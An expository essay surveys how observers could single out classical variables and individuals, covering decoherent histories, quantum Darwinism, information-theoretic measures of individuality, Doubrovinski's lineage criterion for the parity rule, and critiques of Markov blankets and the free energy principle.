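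Perfectly predictable variables are easy to construct. One can choose a complete set of alternatives at one moment and, for every other moment, the alternatives that the equations of motion make equivalent to them. Knowing which alternative holds at one moment then determines which holds at every other. Gell-Mann and Hartle call this example somewhat artificial. The variable may be a particle's position at one moment and a complicated combination of fields across the universe at another. No sense organ could follow it, because a sense organ such as an eye responds to the same kind of quantity from one day to the next.

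The argument therefore works better if it requires variables to be predictable and to remain accessible to the same physical device. Quasiclassical variables meet this requirement. It is much less clear that Lloyd's do, because each of his basis states describes the entire universe, and an observer can access only a small part of it.

There may also be other quasiclassical realms, with their own approximate laws in unfamiliar variables. The physicist Alexei Starobinsky told Gell-Mann and Hartle that some science fiction writers call these "goblin worlds". To count as different from ours, such a realm would have to differ by more than a unitary map, because Gell-Mann and Hartle, like Soulas and colleagues, treat descriptions related by such a map as equivalent. Gell-Mann and Hartle see no paradox in observers inhabiting such a realm. But if these observers exist, not all IGUSes prefer our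 variables.

### Records and copies

The philosopher Simon Saunders argues from what an observer is made of, rather than from what is useful to it, as Gell-Mann and Hartle do. In *Decoherence, relative states, and evolutionary adaptation* (1993), he presents a model of evolutionary adaptation and argues that it implies decoherence. He published a second paper on the subject in 1994 and later summarised the reasoning in *The Everett Interpretation* (2004). He reasons that any observer, whether a computer, an amoeba or a human, is a complex system that must store records and process information. Only stable sequences of states can make up such a system, and only decohering sequences are stable enough to hold reliable records.

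On this view, observers don't choose between decohering variables and other kinds, because without decoherence there would be no observers. The reasoning also applies to heredity, since a genome is a record that has to last long enough for an organism to copy it. But decoherence is necessary, not sufficient, because many decoherent sets are nothing like the classical world. Saunders's argument still needs something like Gell-Mann and Hartle's second step to reach quasiclassical variables.

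The physicist Wojciech Zurek developed two ideas about systems and their environments that help explain which records last. Suppose photons scatter off a qubit, and each photon leaves in one of two slightly different states, depending on whether the qubit's value is 0 or 1. If the overlap between these two states is 0.9, where 1 would mean they are identical, a single photon reveals little about the qubit. But each photon multiplies the interference between 0 and 1 by 0.9, so after 100 photons only about 0.00003 of it remains.

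Zurek's predictability sieve ranks a system's starting states by how much entropy they gain from contact with the environment. In this example, a qubit that starts as 0 or 1 gains none. An equal superposition gains almost 1 bit, and a superposition with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gains about 0.47 bits. The sieve therefore selects 0 and 1 as the states for keeping a record. For an oscillator in weak contact with its environment, it selects compact wave packets, the closest quantum counterpart of a body with a definite position and momentum. Carroll and Singh's score uses entropy in a similar way, but to compare different splits rather than states within one split.

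Zurek's other idea, quantum Darwinism, concerns the information that the photons carry away. With the best possible measurement, someone who catches any 20 of the 100 photons can tell 0 from 1 with an error rate of about 0.4%. Five people could each catch 20 different photons and would almost always agree, without disturbing the qubit or each other's photons. The sign of a superposition is much harder to find. If every photon carried a perfect copy of the qubit's value, you would have to measure the qubit together with all 100 photons to find the sign, and missing one would leave you with no information about it. The name refers to how some information multiplies in the environment, and the theory does not require living things.

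Quantum Darwinism is a good explanation of why observers of separate origin would agree about the position of a rock. We see most things by catching a small fraction of the light they scatter, and so do other animals with eyes. But the explanation assumes that the qubit is already separate from the photons, and the photons from one another, so it doesn't explain what singles out these subsystems. It does support the idea that observers who can each intercept part of the same environment would come to prefer the same variables.

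### Whether the classical world will last

Dowker and Kent, in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, object that decoherent histories do not explain why we should keep experiencing a quasiclassical world. A set of histories that has been quasiclassical up to now can continue in many decoherent ways, most of which are not quasiclassical. Gell-Mann and Hartle argue that creatures whose evolution is best described in quasiclassical terms will naturally perceive a quasiclassical world that persists. Dowker and Kent think this argument relies on assumptions about a theory of experience that nobody has yet produced.

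Okon and Sudarsky describe a possible reply, which is to continue the histories with the same quasiclassical variables. These might fail to decohere in the far future, but not abruptly. So a quasiclassical continuation is available for a long time, but Dowker and Kent want to know why our experience should follow that one. Natural selection doesn't answer this, because it acts only on past success. Our ancestors' success in tracking quasiclassical variables would have given us the same eyes and brains whichever continuation described tomorrow.

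Dowker and Kent conclude that quantum mechanics needs an additional principle to select a set of histories. They are attracted to one of Gell-Mann and Hartle's proposals, which is to find a natural measure of how classical a set is that would rank one set far above the rest. Nobody had found such a measure when Dowker and Kent wrote. Hartle finds the idea of an additional principle interesting, but he would rather look for an explanation within the existing theory.

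### The circularity objection

Okon and Sudarsky argue that evolution cannot explain why there is a quasiclassical realm rather than some other kind, because evolution itself requires one. Natural selection needs a varied population, heredity and an environment in which some organisms die and others reproduce, all of which presuppose a quasiclassical world. Okon and Sudarsky conclude that the evolutionary argument is at best a form of the anthropic principle: we find ourselves in a quasiclassical realm because we could not exist in any other.

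Okon and Sudarsky also ask whether an IGUS can choose its realm. If it can, someone has to explain how a creature on Earth could settle which facts hold throughout the universe at all times, including before the creature existed. If it can't, the other realms seem to serve no purpose in the theory. Gell-Mann and Hartle had already said it is better to say that an IGUS "evolves to exploit" a realm than that it chooses one. Okon and Sudarsky think this leaves the matter unclear.

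The best reply to the circularity objection is to restrict the claim to a single realm. Gell-Mann and Hartle recommend using words like "happen" and "exist" only for alternatives within one realm. The quasiclassical realm contains populations, environments and deaths, so we can ask without circularity why organisms there evolved to detect the positions of things rather than delicate superpositions. Hartle states the conjecture only for IGUSes that we can already describe in quasiclassical terms. Okon and Sudarsky therefore go too far when they say that none of the elements of natural selection seem to be present.

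But on this reply, evolution no longer explains the realm. Comparing the probability of IGUSes across realms doesn't restore that explanation, because quantum mechanics assigns no probabilities to the realms themselves. If IGUSes had a probability of 0.9 in one realm and 0.01 in another, it would not follow that we are 90 times as likely to be in the first.

Hartle has compared the way "what happened" depends on the realm to the way "at the same time" depends on the frame of reference in special relativity. Okon and Sudarsky respond that relativity has a single spacetime that yields every observer's view, while decoherent histories offers only separate pictures and a rule against using two together. Gell-Mann and Hartle can reply that all realms share the same Hamiltonian and initial state. But Okon and Sudarsky doubt that observers could ever learn the initial state if the past itself depends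 on the realm.

Two conclusions survive even if the charge of circularity holds. The first is Saunders's, which survives because it concerns what records require and doesn't need evolution to select a realm. If he is right, anything that adapts by keeping records consists of decohering states, wherever it occurs. The second is that, within a quasiclassical realm, selection favours organisms that track variables that are regular, accessible and widely copied into the environment. Unrelated organisms would converge on this preference, on other planets as well as on Earth.

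A preference for predictable variables does not by itself lead observers to divide the world into individuals. An observer who tracked the energy and matter in every small volume of a field would still need a reason to group some of those volumes as a rabbit.

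## Finding individuals by the information they carry forward

One reason to group some of the volumes in a field as a rabbit is that we can predict a lot about their state a second later from their combined present state. We can predict less about the left half of a rabbit from that half alone, because its next state depends so much on the right half. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues used this idea to define an individual as a group of variables that carries information from its past into its future. Individuality comes in degrees, because some groups carry more information than others. They published a revised version under the same title in 2020.

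Defining individuals by the information they carry forward was meant to give visitors to another planet a procedure they could use with little idea of what life there would look like. Biologists often recognise individuals by features such as a membrane, an immune system or the ability to reproduce, but these are unreliable even on Earth. Most worker ants never reproduce, yet their colony persists and adapts. A virus's genome encodes only a small fraction of the proteins needed to make another virus, and the host cell supplies the rest. The definition mentions none of these features, so it allows individuals at any level, including inside other individuals.

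### Measures of autonomy and closure

Suppose we divide the variables into a system in state S and an environment in state E, and write S′ for the system's next state. The proposal uses three quantities and the difference between two of them:

A* = I(S′;S)

nC = I(S′;E|S)

A = I(S′;S|E)

A* is the number of bits that the system's present state, S, provides about its next state, S′. nC (for "not closed") is the number of bits that the environment's state, E, adds when S is already known. When nC is zero, the system has informational closure. A is the number of bits that S adds when E is already known. Since A* + nC and A + I(S′;E) both equal the total information that S and E provide about S′, the difference A* − A equals I(S′;E) − nC. This difference is large when E predicts S′ well but adds no information beyond what S already provides.

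Systems of a single bit make the measures easier to compare.

| How the bit behaves | A* | nC | A | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its value, but flips one time in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Becomes S XOR E, with S and E independent and fair | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Keeps its value and always matches the environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies an environment that is a fresh coin toss each time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

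The bit that flips one time in ten resembles a gene that parents pass on with occasional mutations. A perfect copy would carry 1 bit forward, and the errors reduce this by 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The environment makes no difference, so A* and A are equal.

The XOR bit stays the same when the environment's bit is 0 and flips when it is 1. Neither S nor E alone predicts S′, but together they determine it, just as the two coins determined the referee's record. Krakauer and colleagues associate a high A with colonies of microbes, which hold little information about their surroundings in advance and regulate themselves through constant interaction with those surroundings.

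The matching bit resembles coat colour in hares that are white where the ground is snowy and brown elsewhere. Coat colour in one generation predicts coat colour in the next, so A* = 1. The coat adds nothing to that prediction if the colour of the ground is already known, so A = 0. A well-adapted organism scores this way on these measures. The copying bit has no memory and is determined entirely by its environment, like a vortex that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid.

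The 2020 version therefore calls A* organismal individuality, A colonial individuality and nC environmentally determined individuality. The 2014 preprint instead predicted a high A for organisms and a high A* − A for colonies, where system and environment were expected to act in synergy. The later labels fit the mathematics better, because XOR, the standard example of synergy, has an A* − A of −1, the lowest value possible for one bit.

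The revised paper also divides the information about S′ into four portions: unique to the system, unique to the environment, shared (available from either one) and complementary (available only from both together). Each bit in the table belongs to just one portion. A* is the system's unique information plus the shared information, while A is the system's unique information plus the complementary information. Researchers dispute how to calculate the portions in less extreme cases, but A*, A and nC don't depend on which method is used.

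A high A* does not mean that the system is responsible for its own persistence. In one example, Krakauer and colleagues simulate an environment that changes on about 1.8% of steps. If the system copies that environment, then A* = 0.87, nC = 0.13 and A = 0. They describe the information as having moved into the system. But a weathervane in a place where the wind rarely changes would have the same values, and it has no memory. A = 0 does not distinguish the weathervane from the hares, whose coat colour is inherited, because A is 0 for them too. Observation alone cannot separate the two cases when system and environment always match, because "S′ copies S" and "S′ copies E" produce the same data.

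The measures don't distinguish living things from other stores of information either. A bit on a hard disk can have A* = A = 1. Krakauer and colleagues accept that a theory of living individuals also needs some mechanism that corrects deviations, such as the one that keeps an animal's temperature steady.

### Enlarging the boundary

To find the best boundary one could compare every division into system and environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* puts the number at 2ⁿ − 2 for *n* variables. For ten variables that is 1,022, twice the 511 splits counted earlier, because it now matters which group is the system. Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system and moving variables into it from the environment one at a time. If V is the variable that moves and R is the rest of the environment, then

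new nC = nC − I(S′;V|S) + I(V′;R|S,V,S′)

The subtracted term is information that used to enter V from outside and is now internal. The added term is information that R brings to V. If a move raises A* and lowers nC, we have probably captured more of the individual.

Suppose the environment of an XOR bit *a* includes the bit *b* that controls it, and *b* always keeps its value. On its own, *a* has A* = 0 and nC = 1. Moving *b* out of the environment and grouping it with *a* improves both, giving A* = 2 and nC = 0. Adding a coin that is tossed again at every step would change neither number, so the coin stays in the environment. But adding a bit *c* that keeps its value raises A* to 3 and leaves nC at 0, even though *c* never interacts with *a* or *b*.

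Adding a second animal's limbs to a system that consists of the first animal raises A*, because A* measures how well the enlarged system predicts all of itself, limbs included. The preprint says that including the limbs would be unlikely to improve our predictions of the first animal, which is true if we still predict only that animal. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither A* nor A can fall as the system grows. The whole world therefore has the highest A* and A, and its nC is 0 because it has no environment. The 2020 paper concludes that the measures are "not sufficient" to locate precise boundaries without a penalty on size, but it doesn't propose one, so where the individual ends depends on the penalty a researcher chooses.

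Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, divided A* by the number of variables. In the example, *a* and *b* together have 1 bit per variable. If *c* flips one time in ten, adding it lowers the average to 0.84, so it stays outside. (If *c* never flips, there is a tie.)

They applied this to a simulated ecosystem with 1,024 possible species, which help or harm one another at random and sometimes mutate into one another. For each mutation rate they ran 10,000 simulations and measured how well the populations of a group of species predicted those same populations one generation later. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did, and groups of five or six usually scored highest. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where no population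 remains stable, single species scored highest.

Rajpal and colleagues divided by group size to correct a bias in estimates for large groups, and a different correction might favour a different size. Their control experiment is more convincing. When every species affected every other equally, no organisation appeared in groups larger than two, so the result does depend on which species interact. They also treat the groups as units of natural selection, but a group can be predictable even if selection doesn't act on it as a unit.

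Living cells seem to become more or less individual over time. *Community First Theory* reports related measurements on *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as one cell divided into a small community. Early on, 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, when there were eight cells, 27% met the paper's criterion for being informationally closed. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

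A penalty on size would still leave the choice of variables and time step open, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two independent fair bits might exchange values at every step. Each bit's next value then depends entirely on the other bit, so A* = 0, A = 0 and nC = 1. But if we describe the pair by whether the two bits agree, swapping them changes nothing, and this variable has A* = 1 and nC = 0. If we instead keep the original bits but look only at every second step, each bit has its original value every time we look, so both have A* = 1 and nC = 0.

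Krakauer and colleagues hope that the search for individuals will itself help identify the right variables and time scale. But for the swapping bits, the search supports incompatible choices equally well. The measures are therefore better evidence for a convergent preference than for an intrinsic one. Observers who can measure the same variables and need predictions over the same interval have a reason to draw the same boundaries.

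### Patterns that move

So far, an individual has been a fixed set of variables. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on the state of their neighbours. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across this grid. No fixed division of the cells into system and environment will find the glider, because it occupies different cells as it moves. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that a general definition of an entity must allow entities to occupy different variables over time, to extend over several variables and moments, and to exist in one run of a system but not in another.

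Biehl's candidates are spatiotemporal patterns. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) defines such a pattern as the particular values of any chosen set of variables at any chosen times. A pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable, much as half a living rabbit makes the other half very likely. To test a pattern, one cuts it into parts in every possible way and calculates for each cut

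log₂ [p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)]

The lowest result is the pattern's complete local integration, which has to be above zero.

For the bit that flips one time in ten, the pattern "1, then 1" has a probability of 0.45, while the probabilities of its parts multiply to 0.25. The result is 0.85 bits, so this pattern is an entity. The pattern "1, then 0" has a probability of 0.05, and its result is −2.32 bits, so it isn't an entity. The average over all such patterns, weighted by probability, is 0.53 bits, which equals A*. The test thus applies the idea behind A* to a single run.

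The test also rules out irrelevant variables without needing a penalty on size. If we add an unrelated coin to the pattern "1, then 1", separating the coin from the rest gives exactly zero, so the larger pattern fails. The test covers a pattern's whole history at once, so we don't have to match up objects from one moment to the next. When two gliders collide and a glider comes out, methods that find objects separately at each moment don't settle which of the earlier gliders it continues.

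However, the test is very permissive. If a bit is set by a fair coin flip, never changes, and is observed at three moments, the patterns "first and second", "second and third", "first and third" and "all three" each score 1 bit, which gives four overlapping entities where we would want one. Biehl points out that a soap bubble would also qualify, and that an agent must also perceive, act and pursue goals. The measure is also hard to compute. A pattern of ten values has 115,974 possible cuts, and the thesis works through only systems of two binary variables.

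### Telling exact copies apart

Reproduction raises a further difficulty. Suppose a bit copies itself to a second place, and both bits then keep their value. We would say that one thing has become two. But each bit's value can be inferred with certainty from the other's, so the pair passes Biehl's test as a single entity. Each bit's environment also contains the other copy, so each has A = 0, even if it would persist just as well alone.

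In the preprint *Individuality from information and intervention* (November 2026), Doubrovinski argues that no measure of the contents of two exact copies can tell them apart. The argument uses algorithmic information, which needs no probabilities. K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If x and y are exact copies, the program only has to repeat its input, so K(x|y) and K(y|x) are both a small constant, however complex the object is. But changing one copy changes that copy's future and need not change the other's.

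Suppose two systems each consist of a row of cells, with two bits per cell. In the first system nothing ever changes. In the second, the first bit of each cell stays put and the second bit moves one cell to the right at every step. If the first bits hold the same message at two places and all the second bits are zero, both systems stay still forever and look exactly alike, so no analysis of their undisturbed histories could reveal the difference. If we then replace both bits in each cell of the left copy with random bits, nothing reaches the right copy in the first system, but half of the random bits arrive there after a delay in the second.

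The same kind of test distinguishes the weathervane from the hares. If we turn the vane by hand, the wind turns it back, but a hare with an altered coat-colour gene passes the alteration to its offspring.

A criterion for individuals has to measure how much information about a change reaches later cells, as well as which cells the change affects. Suppose one rule moves each cell's contents along unchanged, while another replaces them with a single bit that records whether the number of 1s was odd. With suitable starting contents, both rules produce the same history, and changing a cell affects the same later cells under both. But the second rule destroys almost all the information in a large cell.

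Doubrovinski therefore defines a lineage as a series of regions, one for each time step, that meets the following conditions for some threshold of *k* bits. The contents change by at most *k* bits from one step to the next. If the contents of an earlier region are replaced, at least three quarters of the possible replacements can each be worked out from a later region with at most *k* extra bits. A program of at most *k* bits must also be able to find the later region. Lineages belong to the same individual if changes can pass between them. An individual divides when its lineages can no longer affect one another.

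Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one while someone stores the old planks and builds a second ship from them. The original ship divides in two, and there is no further fact about which of the two is the original. This holds only if the shipwright copies each old plank. If he shapes the new planks without regard to the old ones, a dent in the original leaves no trace in the repaired ship, which then fails the second condition.

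Living things pose a similar problem because they repair themselves. A healed cut or a fever that has passed may leave hardly any trace, so a requirement that changes persist suits genes better than bodies. Krakauer and colleagues thought their own account left out the correction of such deviations.

### What is proved for the parity rule

The main theorems concern the parity rule on a square grid, under which a cell becomes 1 at each step if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Doubrovinski states that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction. That is a reason to check the proofs, and the central argument is short.

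Each step adds four copies of the grid, shifted one cell north, south, east and west, with 1 + 1 = 0. Two steps give sixteen shifted copies. North then east has the same effect as east then north, so those two cancel, and so do all the other mixed pairs. This leaves four copies, each shifted 2 cells in one of the four directions. Repeating the argument gives four shifts of 4 cells after 4 steps, 8 cells after 8 steps, and so on. A pattern in a square of side *q* therefore appears as four separate exact copies whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least *q*.

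At other times the information is still there but scrambled. In the square that moves east by one cell per step, the easternmost column is an exact copy of the parent's, because no other column of the parent can have reached it. The next column contains the parent's next column plus contributions from the easternmost one, which we already know and can subtract. Continuing westward recovers the whole parent. Changes spread by at most one cell per step, so from step *q* onwards no change in one of the four moving squares can ever reach another.

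By the theorem, these lineages form one individual at the start and exactly four from step *q* on. This holds for every threshold from some fixed constant up to about *q*² bits, the capacity of the parent's square. Doubrovinski treats the width of this range as a degree of individuality. For a 4 × 4 pattern, the range is at most 16 bits wide, and the unspecified constants could easily leave no valid thresholds, so the theorem is informative mainly for large patterns.

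It also assumes that we follow those four squares. A second theorem drops this assumption and covers any connected region that determines the parent, is nearly as small as possible, and can be found by a short program. At large powers of two, every such region lies almost entirely within one of the four squares. The region has to be connected because half of the eastern square and the complementary half of the western square together also determine the parent exactly, although no change can pass between the two halves.

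Doubrovinski conjectures, but has not proved, that following all such regions through time always gives four individuals. The difficult cases are the steps between powers of two. For a 4 × 4 parent, calculations found only four squares that determine the parent in most of the steps tested, but sixteen at steps 12 and 20.

The parity rule also treats all regions of a given shape the same way, even if their cells are empty, so it gives no reason to start with the parent's square. This limitation matters more for the question of natural divisions. Doubrovinski's test for a preferred region requires changes inside it to carry forward and changes in the cells just around it not to interfere, which is similar to the condition for a Markov blanket. For a 4 × 4 square, changes in the surrounding ring leave no trace in the eastern square after 8, 16 or 32 steps, but they leave 12 bits there after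 5, 7 or 9. These numbers are the same wherever the square is and whatever it contains.

The method also takes the cells as given and assumes that each can be set independently. Doubrovinski concedes that information cannot provide this starting point. If we may recode whole configurations however we like, a single history contains no parts, and two copies are indistinguishable from one. The same issue arose with the traps and detectors that defined quantum subsystems in the laboratory.

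Even when the cells are given, preferred individuals require a rule that creates boundaries. If a membrane is just a state of some cells, a random change to those cells breaks it open. If the rule makes the membrane unchangeable, the boundary is built in from the start. Doubrovinski suggests a membrane that repairs itself after damage, but leaves open whether one can construct such a rule and prove that the test selects the regions inside the membrane.

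## Markov blankets as boundaries

A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary around a system. Someone who knows enough about the boundary would learn nothing more about the inside by examining the surroundings. For example, most of the nutrients, heat and chemical signals that affect the inside of a cell must first pass through its membrane. If all of them did, the membrane would be a Markov blanket. Unlike informational closure, a Markov blanket allows the environment to influence the system, as long as the influence passes through the boundary.

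The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, in his work on reasoning with probabilities. Let Z be the variables inside, B some variables around them, and E everything else. B is a blanket for Z if

p(z, e | b) = p(z | b) p(e | b)

or, in terms of information, if I(Z;E|B) = 0. Many authors reserve the term for the smallest set that meets this condition.

### A chain of five variables

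Suppose five people pass a one-bit message along a line, and X₁ to X₅ are their versions of it. The first person tosses a fair coin to choose the message, and each of the others mishears it one time in ten. X₁ and X₃ have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but someone who knows X₂ learns nothing more about X₃ from X₁, because X₁ can affect X₃ only through X₂. Similarly, X₅ adds nothing about X₃ for someone who knows X₄. The Markov blanket of X₃ is therefore {X₂, X₄}, and the blanket of every other interior variable likewise consists of its two neighbours.

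Groups of variables have blankets too. For example, X₁ and X₄ screen off the pair {X₂, X₃} from X₅. Excluding the empty set and the whole chain, there are 30 ways to choose an inside, and 14 of them have a blanket with at least one variable beyond it. One of the 14 is {X₁, X₃}, which isn't a connected piece of the chain. All of these blankets follow from which variables are directly connected, so having a blanket does not show that a group of variables is a thing.

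In a network with branches, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm that responds to motion and, by accident, to power surges. A burglar or a cat can cause the motion. The blanket of "motion" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs there because, if the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes motion more likely.

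Blankets are just as common in physical systems. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that every microscopic element has one at every moment. In a row of cells where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, the blanket of one cell at one step is ten values: three from the step before, three from the step after, and two on each side at the same step. The cell has this blanket whether the row contains an organised pattern or random noise.

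### From a boundary to an agent

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets part of the free energy principle, his theory of organisms and of persisting things in general. The theory divides a blanket into sensory states, which external states affect directly, and active states, which are the rest of the blanket and usually affect external states. In a bacterium, the receptors would be sensory and the flagella active. Internal and external states do not directly affect each other.

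The version in Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) also assumes a steady state, in which the system keeps moving but the probability of finding it in any given state no longer changes. Each state of the blanket then has a most probable internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If these match up suitably, each internal state corresponds to a distribution over external states, and one can interpret the internal state as a belief about the external states.

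Variational free energy measures how good such a belief is. For an observation *y*, it is

F = D − log₂ p(y)

where D is zero if the belief is the one that Bayes' theorem recommends and positive otherwise. The other term, −log₂ p(y), is the surprise of the observation. Suppose half of all watermelons are ripe, and that a knock sounds resonant on four in five ripe melons and one in five unripe ones. A resonant knock has a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit. Someone who hears it and still gives ripeness a probability of 50% has a free energy of 1.32 bits. Revising the belief to 80%, as Bayes' theorem recommends, lowers this to 1 bit. Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief, while action can lower it by bringing about less surprising observations.

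According to the free energy principle, the internal and active states of a persisting thing change as if to minimise free energy. Kirchhoff and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this lets us think of any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent, which optimises the evidence for its own existence.

The example of five people in a line shows that a blanket contributes little to that conclusion. By Friston's rule, X₂ is a sensory state of X₃ and X₄ is an active state. The third person only repeats a message, yet X₃ could be called a belief about X₁ because it matches X₁ 82% of the time. A blanket also screens off each side from the other, so it gives no reason to call the inside, rather than the outside, the agent.

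A defender could reply that the message passes along the line only once, so the chain has no steady state and the principle doesn't apply to it. That is fair, but the principle then depends heavily on the assumption of a steady state, which has its own difficulties.

### The steady-state assumption

Even if inside and outside don't influence each other directly, the boundary between them may not be a Markov blanket at steady state. Suppose an outdoor thermometer follows the air temperature with a lag, and an indoor dial follows the thermometer with a further lag. If the thermometer reads 20 degrees and the dial still reads 15, the thermometer has probably been rising, so the air is probably warmer than 20. The dial therefore provides information about the air beyond the thermometer's present reading, even though the thermometer is the only link between the air and the dial.

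Let *e*, *b* and *z* be the deviations of the air, thermometer and dial from their averages. A simple linear model is

e′ = −e + noise

b′ = e − b + noise

z′ = b − z + noise

If the noise in each instrument has a tenth of the variance of the noise in the air, then across moments when the thermometer gives the same reading, the air and the dial have a correlation of −0.29, whereas a Markov blanket requires zero. The correlation would be exactly zero if neighbouring variables influenced each other equally in both directions and the noise were equal throughout, but few organisms affect the weather as strongly as it affects them.

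In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai identified further assumptions that the derivation needs. Bruineberg and colleagues note that Friston's 2013 paper *Life as We Know It* left out several non-trivial assumptions, some of which Friston and colleagues included in 2021. Much of the literature published in between ignored these assumptions.

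In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined linear systems, whose steady states can be calculated exactly. They argued that the principle, as usually written, is uninformative about the dynamics of many physical systems. They also found an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most probable state. The ambiguity matters because the principle's interpretation in terms of beliefs relies on most probable internal states.

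Defenders accepted much of this. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the derivations largely correct but not fatal, and agreed that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, said the critique had improved the field's understanding of the principle, but argued that it misinterprets surprise and free energy, particularly where their minima lie. Beck and Ramstead cite Heins and Da Costa's *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) among the works that set out when blankets are guaranteed at steady state.

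Sakthivadivel conjectured that the principle would regain its explanatory power if it were applied to whole paths through time instead of states at a moment. This solves the problem with the thermometer, because someone with a complete record of its readings learns nothing more about the air from the dial. In general, if the inside and outside don't directly influence each other and their noise is independent, the path of whatever lies between them is a blanket. But this makes blankets common again, so the path-based version needs another criterion for which of them are the boundaries of things.

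### Blankets in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object to how people use Markov blankets, even when the mathematics is correct. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for working out which variables in a model are relevant to which others, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their environments. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to the mountains.

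Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup". Particles move through a viscous fluid and influence each other only at short range. A third of them can't exert electrochemical forces on the others. Friston recorded which particles affected which at the end of the run and labeled the eight most densely connected internal. He then traced their blanket and divided it into sensory and active states. In a picture of the result, the blanket surrounds the internal particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

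Bruineberg and colleagues find the picture unsurprising, because densely packed particles with short-range forces will have their blankets nearby. The result also depends on several choices. Friston counted electrochemical forces but ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation, and a different threshold for treating two particles as connected would have changed the network. Most importantly, somebody must choose what is inside before the procedure can identify a blanket.

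In an earlier version of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues argued that people can either keep the original concept of a Markov blanket, which is sound but settles no philosophical questions, or add premises about what such blankets are in the world. With the second option, any philosophical conclusions depend mostly on the added premises, which the mathematics can't justify.

Some replies defend the view that the boundaries are real. *Bayesian realism and structural representation* (2022) argues that describing organisms' boundaries as blankets does not mistake a model for the world. It appeals to a form of structural realism, roughly the view that successful models capture the structure of what they describe. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think that sharply distinguishing the two interpretations neglects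 a continuum between them.

Other replies treat the boundary as something an observer represents. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that a creature must represent its own boundary to work out what its actions caused, which places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". Yon and Corlett (2022) similarly suggest that people and other animals may use something like a blanket to model where they end and the world begins. This hypothesis about minds could be true even if blankets were useless for finding organisms.

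Another possible reply is that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to treat blankets as mere tools. This seems reasonable, since someone studying a rabbit's immune system might stop at its skin, while someone studying how it keeps warm might include the burrow. But on this view, the extra assumptions select the boundary. Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, Mind, Agency*, want those assumptions to fit a plausible Darwinian account of organisms, and argue that in recent uses of blankets they don't.

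### Flames, cells and moving blankets

Living things and flames constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. Some critics concluded that Markov blankets can't describe either, because the literature usually tied a blanket to a fixed set of components. Beck and Ramstead agree that requiring fixed components is a mistake. The requirement excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, since the burning material keeps changing, but allows any stretch of the fuse to count as a thing.

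Beck and Ramstead let the blanket move. In a simple model of a fuse, the boundary is the point between the burned and unburned parts, where the temperature equals the ignition temperature. That point can travel along the fuse even though no piece of the fuse moves. Allowing such boundaries greatly increases the number of possible blankets, so Beck and Ramstead choose the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system's dynamics.

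Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels every measured element at every moment as internal, boundary or external. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from internal to external. Each label links the element to one of three small groups of variables, which summarise the inside, the boundary and the environment. The inside and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the summary variables. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the best score, which rewards fit and penalises complexity.

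They tested it on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end knocks out the ball at the other. An older method for finding fixed blankets always selected the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly during collisions. Its second most common result labelled the stationary balls as the boundary, the swinging ball on one side as the object, and the one on the other side as the environment. Both ways of dividing the same motion match ways people see the toy.

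For the fuse, the algorithm received fuel, oxidiser and temperature readings from 200 simulated flames. In the best-scoring solution, the burning zone was the object, its front and back edges were the boundary, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead. The summary variable for the environment tracked the flame's position better than the internal variable did, which fits poorly with the idea that the inside represents the outside.

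The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system whose state circles one of two centres and occasionally switches between them. The algorithm labelled the state "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" on the way between them. Since there is only one moving point, these labels describe phases of its motion rather than parts of a system.

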